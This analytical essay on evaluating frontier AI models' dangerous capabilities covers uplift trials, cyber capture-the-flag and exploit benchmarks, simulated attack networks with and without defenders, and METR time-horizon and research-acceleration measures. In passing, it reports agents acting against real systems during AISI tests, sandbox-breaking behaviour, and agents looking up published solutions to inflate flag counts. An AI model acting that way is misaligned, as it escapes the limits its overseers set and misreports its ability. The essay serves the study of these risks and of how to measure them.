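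A trial can also compare two AI models, so that no participant has to work without AI. In METR's AI research pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

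The same design would suit biology in one respect, because a developer about to release a model often wants to know how much it adds to the risk from models that people already have. But several capability thresholds use a baseline from before those models existed. To relate a result such as "1.8 times as fast as with the last model" to one of these thresholds, a developer would have to multiply the results of several comparisons, each with its own error, and at least one trial would still need a group without AI.

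### Regular trials as a check on cheaper tests

METR has published a proposal by one of the people behind the laboratory trial for making such evidence routine. A careful trial takes months, but developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out during the laboratory trial's eight weeks. The proposal is therefore to run a large trial about every six months and use it to check the automated tests, which developers would keep using for each new model between trials.

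Trials are limited more by staff than by money. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. By comparison, METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million to create and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. A question set costs little to reuse, but models overtake the experts on most sets within months, and after that the set loses much of its value for rule-out claims. Many of a trial's costs are fixed, so a trial with 500 people, enough to detect a doubling from the same low base rate, would cost less than the $6.2 million obtained by multiplying the cost per participant by 500.

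Checking a question set in this way would take several trials. One trial gives a single test score and a single uplift, which could fit many different relationships between the two. Two trials a year would give four such pairs after two years, all from different generations of models. Participants in the laboratory trial could also switch between three companies' models, so there is no single test score to compare with the result. Future trials could give each arm one model, or test a weak and a strong model in separate arms, but each extra arm would need more people.

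METR says the proposal works only if a developer can undo a release, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers. In that case, six months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so a later trial that shows serious uplift comes too late to affect that release. Even for models on a company's own servers, METR wants developers to build and test stronger safeguards before a trial shows a need for them, because good classifiers can take months to develop.

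## Cyber exercises: capture-the-flag tasks, simulated networks and real software

Cyber tests can come very close to the dangerous task, whereas biology trials have to stop well short of it. Testers can let a model break into real software on an isolated machine, which they then delete. This makes the extrapolation inference easier to support, in some ways, for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. But most cyber tests leave out human defenders, who may notice an intruder and respond.

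### What a captured flag records

In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find a hidden string, called a flag. The flag might be in a file on a badly secured web server, where the model can reach it only by exploiting a weakness. A program checks the submitted string, so no expert has to judge the answer, and lucky guesses are practically impossible. The scoring inference is therefore usually strong, as long as the model hasn't found the flag published online. But the score records only whether the model submitted the right flag. It gives no credit for partial progress and doesn't penalize a model for crashing part of the server along the way.

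The best-known set, Cybench, dates from 2024. Its 40 tasks came from four professional-level competitions, and its creators rated each task by how long the fastest human team took. The best model at the time solved fewer than one in five without help. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 was solving 93% on the first attempt. In April, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench task it was given.

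Scores are also rising on harder task sets. No model could complete UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Near-perfect scores can't support a rule-out claim, and they also make strong models hard to tell apart. The research group Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that the difference was hard to see on the benchmarks people first used to compare them because both models scored close to the maximum.

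### Known flaws in real software

Capture-the-flag tasks are usually puzzles designed to be solvable. More realistic tests use flaws that people have found and fixed in real software. These tests depend on the difference between a vulnerability, a flaw that might help an attacker, and an exploit, working code that takes advantage of one. Many vulnerabilities only make a program crash and don't let an attacker break in.

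Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers four exploit tests, which the company ran with the safeguards off. In the Firefox 147 test, the model receives crashes that an earlier model found in that browser version and has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret. The OSS-Fuzz test is named after Google's fuzzing service, which feeds programs unusual inputs until something breaks. In this test, the model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no clues about the flaws, and has to find a flaw and then get as far as it can towards controlling the program.

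| Test and measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: took full control of the program | 4 times | 13 times | 17 times |
| Firefox 147: built a full exploit | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws, with Mythos 5.1 slightly behind the other two, but Mythos 5.1 is the best at exploiting them. A developer that tested only for discovery would have missed the change in exploitation, which matters most to an attacker. The lead of 17 over 13 could easily be chance, but the gap between Opus 5 and the two Mythos models appears in both tests. Anthropic says it didn't train Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks and describes it as "substantially behind Mythos 5" at exploitation.

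The model succeeded in 245 of 250 trials (98%), but Anthropic's test runs the browser's JavaScript engine without the process sandbox and other outer defences that protect a real user. An exploit that works in the test therefore wouldn't necessarily take over anyone's computer. The model also chooses which crash to develop into an exploit, so a few unusually exploitable flaws could account for many of the successes.

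ExploitBench, another of the four, gives partial credit. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and divides the work of exploiting each one into 16 measurable achievements. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 of the 16 and built a complete exploit in 222 of 410 runs. Partial credit is useful for a rule-out claim because it shows how far a failing model is from success. A pass-or-fail test gives the same score to every model that never finishes an exploit, even one that always reaches the last step.

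ExploitGym is broader, with 869 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system. An agent gets credit only if it used the flaw it was given, and Anthropic has the model under test judge whether it did. A more independent judge would strengthen the scoring inference. Requiring the given flaw makes the score a conservative measure of danger, since an attacker who got in through a different flaw would still have succeeded.

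Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2, released in November, could rediscover 1,829 vulnerabilities that other people had already published. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model found 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. A fairer test of discovery would use only flaws published after the model's training data ends.

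### Simulated networks

An exploit for one program is a single step in most attacks. A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out many steps in sequence. AISI built one called The Last Ones, in which the model starts with access to a small company network and has to take it over through a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial equipment, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking that equipment.

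A newer version of the same model then finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would be at least that far ahead about 18% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of a real improvement.

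On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 out of 12 runs, with a fastest run of 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated computing cost of $50.

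GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy network in all 12 runs, which gives a lower bound on its success rate there, just as a string of failures would give an upper bound. A model with a true success rate of *p* succeeds 12 times in a row with probability *p*¹², which is 5% when *p* is about 78%. Astra therefore very probably solves Zero Energy at least three times in four, but these runs don't measure its success rate on other networks.

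Thesis9 also lists what made the exercise easier than a real attack. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards that apply to ordinary customers.

The NCSC responded by urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). That advice is sound even if a good security team would have caught the model, because many organizations don't have such a team.

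### Searches for unknown flaws

The most realistic test of vulnerability discovery is to have a model look for unreported flaws in software that people use. If it finds one, almost no extrapolation is needed, because the test result is itself the outcome the test is meant to predict, and the model can't have memorized the answer.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. At the time, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic couldn't safely publish the details and outsiders couldn't check most of the claim.

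Some of the software's maintainers have since given their own accounts. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled" Mythos 5.1's discovery figures in scans of Firefox, which Mozilla had been hardening with Claude models all year. The maintainer of the program-analysis tool radare2, who writes as pancake, describes in *Myths in R2Land* (2026) receiving 372 bug reports from an Anthropic scanning service in one email. He had already fixed everything an OpenAI service had found earlier in the year, but when he tested the new reports he spotted no false positives.

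If the 372 reports are a fair sample, the false-positive rate is probably below 0.8%. That rate applies to the whole scanning system rather than to the model alone, because the system checks each finding before sending it.

The security company Irregular is building this kind of search into a benchmark. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a mobile-device challenge in which a model combined several flaws in a new way to reach private information. The company has promised a fuller report that includes its scoring method.

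These searches are strong evidence for rule-in claims and very weak evidence for rule-out claims. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in a program, so nobody can calculate what percentage a model found. If a model searches for a week and finds nothing, it may be bad at searching, or the program may be sound.

Comparing models partly gets around this. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that a sixth of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found were missed by every other frontier model the firm tested. At least one other model had found each of the rest. For someone with access to all those models, Mythos 5.2 adds that sixth, which could include the most dangerous bugs.

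### What a real attack adds

Flag tasks leave out some of the work that a damaging attack requires. The attacker has to choose a target worth attacking and get a first foothold in its network. In The Last Ones, AISI gives the model that foothold. The attacker then has to find a route through many machines without knowing whether one exists. Zero Energy tests this, but most flag tasks don't.

The intruder also has to stay unnoticed, perhaps for weeks. AISI's earlier ranges didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. Finally, the intruder has to use the access to cause harm, which capture-the-flag tasks don't test because they give full marks as soon as the model reads the flag. A thief has to recognize which files are valuable and find someone who'll pay for them, and a saboteur has to understand the equipment well enough to break it.

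These omissions matter for Anthropic's own conclusion about Mythos 5.1. The company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements, has two tiers of cyber risk. A Tier 2 model can conduct whole operations alone, with new offensive capabilities and "adaptive persistence". Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said it was getting closer to Tier 2. Each of the four capability tests in the card involves a single program. The tests are good evidence about exploits, but they include no network to persist in and no defender to adapt to, so they can't show whether the model is capable of adaptive persistence.

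### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole attack with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it can make five independent attempts at the whole attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%.

The model can make those retries freely in a range without defenders, but in a guarded network a failed try might alert someone who then locks the model out. If every failure leads to a lockout, the model gets only one try and its chance of success stays at 35%.

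| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Chance of success within five tries |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 100% | 35% |

Defenders can detect an intruder even when a step succeeds. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps, and defenders have a 5% chance of catching it at each step whether or not the step succeeds, a single attempt succeeds 21% of the time (0.9¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰).

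A criminal who doesn't care which company they hit can try another after losing access to one, and with five similar companies to try, the chance of breaking into at least one is back to 88%. Good detection therefore protects the organization that has it much better than it protects the public. The figure without retries applies to a claim about one hardened target, such as a power company, but the figure with retries may be closer for a claim about crime in general, especially if a run costs $50.

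The same arithmetic explains why range results change so suddenly. To complete a 32-step attack 30% of the time, a model needs to succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, assuming the steps are equally hard. To complete it 60% of the time, it needs 98.4%. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete the attack in about 3% of runs, and would probably fail all ten runs of a typical test. Ten failures therefore don't show that the next model will also fail. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always did, but this difference may reflect a fairly modest improvement at each step.

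### Ranges with defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how defenders affect an attack by using AI agents on both sides. The attacker, Opus 4.6, had an hour for each simulated network. With no defenders, it captured all six flags on a network of six machines and 20 of 30 on a network of 30 machines. When the researchers added either one defending agent that controlled every machine or a separate agent on each machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network.

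On the larger network, the defenders won by making every server unreachable. A real company that did this would also have halted its own business. Tests on simulated networks with defenders should therefore also measure whether the network can still provide its normal services.

A defender on only one machine helped much less. The attacker still took four of the six flags on the small network and between 18 and 21 on the large one, mostly by going around the guarded machine. In a more elaborate commercial range that modelled a company, a defending agent slowed the attacker threefold and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%. In a military scenario, the defender reduced that number from all 16 to none.

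The defenders in the commercial ranges had the big advantages of administrator passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics or CYBER RANGES, companies with a commercial interest in AI defence and in ranges. The results still establish that a model that succeeds on an undefended network can fail completely when the same network is defended, so a test without defenders can't replace a test with them.

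AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Success on an undefended range can support a limited rule-in claim like this one. Failure supports a broader rule-out claim, because a model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over one defended by a security team, provided the test gave it enough time and good enough tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are evidence of this kind, but developers can no longer get such evidence from Zero Energy for models as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

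### When the score is too low

Tests without defenders make a model look more dangerous than it is, while small token budgets and poor tools, which developers and testers choose, make it look less dangerous. AISI caps its standard set of cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens per attempt so that it can compare models over time, and says that the cap and its simple scaffold understate what models can do. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the measure it uses to track progress. On the ranges, it allows 100 million tokens and still expects that models would do better with more.

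In half of the ExploitBench runs, the software prompted Mythos 5.1 to keep trying whenever it stopped early without a complete exploit. These reminders raised its average from 11.8 to 12.6 of the 16 achievements, and an attacker could easily do the same.

Equipment failures can look like inability too. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 ten times on Dante, a commercial practice network with 15 machines, eight runs ended early because connections dropped or tools froze. An average of all ten would have reflected these failures more than the model's ability. The same exercise also produced a result that could have overstated ability. A team of Opus 4.6 agents captured 19 of the 27 flags, of which the researchers could verify only 14. They discarded the run because the agents had looked up published solutions.

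*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, makes the stronger claim that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and argues that testers should evaluate the full system of model, tools and autonomy. Booz Allen has an interest in the subject, but its claim fits the experience of pancake, who credited much of the quality of his 372 reports to Anthropic's private scanning software.

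Safety precautions also limit how closely testers can imitate an attacker. AISI used to give agents internet access because real attackers have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI tightened the controls after agents in a few runs acted against real systems. The restriction was necessary, but a model that could have used a public tool or looked up a manual may now score lower than it would if an attacker gave it internet access.

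### Do flag scores predict anything harder?

Opus 4.6 has taken enough of these tests to allow a rough comparison.

| Exercise | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Cybench flag tasks | 93% on the first attempt |
| Dante practice network | 14 of 27 flags (52%) |
| The Last Ones | 16 of 32 steps on average, never finished |
| Eight simulated networks, one hour each | 67 of 164 flags (41%) |
| Two of those networks with every machine defended | No flags |

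Predicting the other results from the Cybench score alone would have led to large overestimates. The comparison is loose because the testers used different tools and budgets, and the networks were harder than the Cybench tasks. The defended and undefended networks are the only tests that differ in one main respect.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) is a better starting point because it puts flag tasks and ranges into one benchmark. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite its finding that models scored about 70% on tests of security knowledge but only 20% to 40% on attacks with several steps, which shows that scores fall as tasks get longer. Before using cheap flag tasks in place of expensive ranges, a developer would also need to know whether the models that do best on flags do best on ranges, which this finding doesn't show.

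One cyber score can't represent all of a model's cyber skills, because models can rank differently from one skill to another. Mythos 5.1 ranked last of three models at finding flaws but first at exploiting them. A small model, alias2-mini, captured no flags as an attacker on the simulated networks, yet as a defender it stopped Opus 4.6 as completely as another copy of Opus 4.6 did. When UK AISI had several frontier models attack a staging copy of its own computer systems, every model found something worth fixing, but the models suited different approaches.

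### Human testers and live networks

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks with permission, so these professionals are a natural standard of comparison. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that in the ARTEMIS study, a team of agents tested a live university network of 8,000 machines alongside ten people and outperformed nine of them. A live network has clutter and odd configurations that a simulation lacks, so this is some of the best evidence that cyber skills carry over from exercises to real systems, though it comes from only one network and ten people. Penetration testers also get credit for reporting many weaknesses, while an attacker may need only one but has to do something harmful with it.

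UK AISI's staging test uses a copy of a real system, with exactly the same detection systems and defences. If an agent breaks something in the copy, nobody loses service.

All of these exercises measure what a model can do alone. But most attackers are people, and the biology trials showed how much a model's own score can differ from the help it gives. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can accomplish with and without a model. Such a trial should be much easier to run for cyberattacks than for biology, because participants could attack a practice network from a laptop instead of working in a laboratory, and the network would record exactly how far they got.

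The trial would be most informative when models fail on their own. If a model always gets stuck at one stage, a skilled person might get it past that stage and let it do the rest, and a test of the model alone would not reveal this danger. The trial would add less if the model can take over a network without help, because a novice who can start it and give it a target gets nearly all of that ability.

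### Testing the extrapolation directly

The best way to find out whether cheap cyber tests predict how well models would perform in real attacks is to give the same models all the tests. Each model would attempt capture-the-flag and exploit tasks, then simulated networks with and without defenders, and finally an authorized attack on a live network. The tools and computing budget would stay the same, so that a drop in score would reflect the harder setting.

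The choice of models matters as much as the number. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate if the sample includes models from 2024 to 2026. Pairs such as Opus 5 and Mythos 5, which are equally good at finding flaws but far apart at exploiting them, would show which skill leads to success on a network. With five models, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.63 for ten models.

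Live tests are hard to repeat because the owner repairs the flaws after the first one. A staging copy like AISI's solves this, since testers can restore it before each model's turn. The defenders should be the people who normally do the job, and they shouldn't know when the attack will come. Testers would record whether the model reached its goal, when someone first noticed the attack, and whether the organization's services kept running.

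AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and to track how AI performs in penetration tests of real systems. If results on the defended ranges matched results on live networks, developers could test every new model on the ranges and run only occasional checks on live networks, which would also reduce how often capable agents operate on real networks.

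## Agent benchmarks: from finished tasks to autonomous research

A cyber exercise can end in an actual break-in, the event that worries people. No test of automated AI research can reproduce the outcome of concern, because the thresholds describe the work of all of a company's researchers, or the company's pace of progress over many months. Testers instead give an agent small software or research tasks and infer how much of the whole job it could do. They use the same results to judge whether a model could pursue a goal for a long time without human direction.

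### Repairs, research tasks and human hours

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems reported in open-source software. The agent changes the code, and automated tests check whether the fix works. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% of the problems and Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9%, so the benchmark has little room left to separate newer models.

METR's RE-Bench is closer to AI research. In one task the agent repairs a damaged language model, and in another it trains a small chat model by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Agents can measure their progress as they go, so they can try many variations and keep the best. In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) reported that Opus 4.5 never passed the chat-model task and that its successor, Opus 4.6, always did.

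METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is based on the five RE-Bench tasks, 157 longer software tasks and 66 very short ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that the model has a 50% chance of succeeding. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts, or estimates the time if nobody has succeeded.

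To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's passes and failures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2. For a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, which is roughly how Opus 4.6 performed, the curve gives:

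| Time a human needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 33% |
| 160 hours (about a working month) | 17% |

The 80% horizon of this model is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 1 hour 11 minutes. By the same formula, its 99% horizon is about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, but the example shows that a model with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks. The last two rows of the table are also extrapolations, since no task in the suite METR used for Opus 4.6 was longer than 30 hours.

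A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a model with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

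### How firm the horizons are

Horizon estimates have very wide error bars. METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because few are long. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at the kind of optimization RE-Bench involves.

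The shape of the fitted curve also means that better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on trivial tasks had made the curve slope gently, which kept it above 50% for longer. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

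The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Its rough correction for this noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also accounted for people's failed attempts, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

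In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) checked whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. It mostly is, except that 30-minute tasks are hardly harder for models than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

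By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the suite. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

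Errors of a factor of two in either direction were common with the old suite, and an error that large would put Astra's horizon anywhere between 20 and 80 hours. The added tasks may be even noisier, because METR had to estimate how long people would take to complete them. The trend is therefore much more certain than the level, which determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

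### Scores and real work

METR's 2025 trial of software developers was the best-known warning against inferring productivity from benchmarks. For each of 246 tasks from open-source projects that 16 experienced developers knew well, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers read and corrected a lot of AI output, in projects where they already knew what to do. Yet they believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

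The trial provides little evidence about current models because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR ran a follow-up with newer tools, which its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists among its efforts to assess how much AI speeds up AI research. Developers who returned from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero.

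The follow-up also had a problem that will affect any later trial. Many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so the trial probably underestimated the speed-up.

Code can also pass automatic tests before the task is finished. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from the developers' projects. The model's code passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to merge into the project because of gaps in documentation, test coverage and code quality. In 2026, METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they also rejected some human-written repairs that the projects had accepted. A high SWE-bench score is therefore stronger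 evidence that a model can make code work than that a team could use the code without more effort.

Both reviews, though, measured how much of the work was finished at the first attempt, which matters most if nobody is supervising the model. Neither compared merge rates with what a model could do after feedback. A human developer whose code is rejected usually revises it, and an agent could do the same.

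The Remote Labor Index tests finished work more directly. It uses real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video, data analysis and web apps, and human evaluators compare the agent's work with the work a professional was paid for. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

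Some of the increase came from better elicitation. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Fable 5 had over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing per project, and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. A company could use the same set-up, so the result is no less real, but the rise from 2.5% overstates how much the models alone improved.

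The index is indirect evidence about agents' ability to do AI research. It shows that skill on benchmarks increasingly carries over to paid work that people judge, and some of that skill probably applies to research too. But clients have already decided what they want made in freelance projects, so the index doesn't test whether agents can choose what to work on, as researchers often must.

### Equal on the index, unequal at work

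Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

None of the six models met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their index scores were nearly the same. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so it is risky to let a model decide when its research is good enough.

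Any rule that predicts work quality from the index alone must make the same prediction for two models with the same index score. If their true averages are 82% and 65%, that prediction is wrong by at least 8.5 points for one of them. If a developer set its threshold at 75% on this kind of work, only the first model would cross it, and no cut-off on the index could separate the two.

An index can hide differences like this because it combines different skills. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that GPT-6 Astra led an earlier version of the ranking with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167 on software engineering alone. Astra made up the difference in mathematics. Someone worried about automated AI research would want to know which of these skills matters more for that research, and the overall score doesn't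 show that.

The averages can also make work seem closer to usable than it is. A report that is 82% of the way to the standard could still be useless because of an error in its main finding. For a claim about replacing staff, the more relevant result is that no task reached the standard. Epoch's tasks also come from one small organization that studies AI rather than building it, and six models are too few to estimate how closely its index tracks work in general.

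### What automatic grading leaves out

Benchmark writers need tasks with a clear goal, a quick result and success that a program can check. Research includes many tasks like this, such as making code run faster. But it also involves choosing which question to pursue, noticing that an experiment is measuring the wrong thing, and deciding when to give up. It may take months to learn whether these judgments were right, so benchmarks rarely include them.

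Training makes the selection worse. Developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, because the check supplies the reward. Models therefore improve fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. A benchmark score can exaggerate how good a model is at the rest of the job, even if the model never saw the benchmark's questions in training.

The work that benchmarks leave out can also limit how much a model speeds up research. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of their time on checkable work and 40% on judgment, and a model does the checkable work ten times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. The job now takes 0.6/10 + 0.4, or 46% of the original time, a speed-up of about 2.2. If the model became a hundred times as fast at checkable work, the speed-up would rise only to about 2.5, so large further gains on benchmarks would hardly change the pace of research.

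METR's November update tested models on some neglected kinds of work. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The reply is that models are improving at this work too, so the gap will close. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from different levels. If a model's horizon on judgment-heavy research were a sixteenth of its horizon on checkable tasks, and both doubled every 3.6 months, judgment-heavy research would lag by four doublings, or a little over 14 months. The ratio would stay the same, but a developer that relied on it for a rule-out claim could no longer make that argument after about a year. The rise in the Remote Labor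 Index also fits this reply.

But the reply assumes that the slower skill follows a steady trend, and there is little data on research judgment to check this. Rewards for choosing a good research direction are slow and uncertain, so reinforcement learning may help less with that skill. On the other hand, METR's test gave no credit for designs that were nearly useful, so a model can improve a lot while its count of useful designs stays at zero. The results from METR and Epoch support the claim that current models don't fully replace researchers. They are weak evidence about how long that will last, and they don't rule out a large speed-up in research, because people can supply the judgment while models do the rest.

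### Evidence from inside the companies

Developers can also observe whether their own research is speeding up, most simply by asking their staff. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's employees informally report that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Surveys are easy to run and can cover work that no benchmark includes, but people judge their own speed poorly. METR (2026) points out that they overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points.

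Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a substantial speed-up before full automation.

Records of output do not rely on self-assessment. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless argued that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold rise implies researchers get more than twice as much done. The argument assumes that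 the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

A more direct measure is how fast the models themselves improve. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes their findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

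METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but describes its 80% estimate as substantially uncertain. It also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

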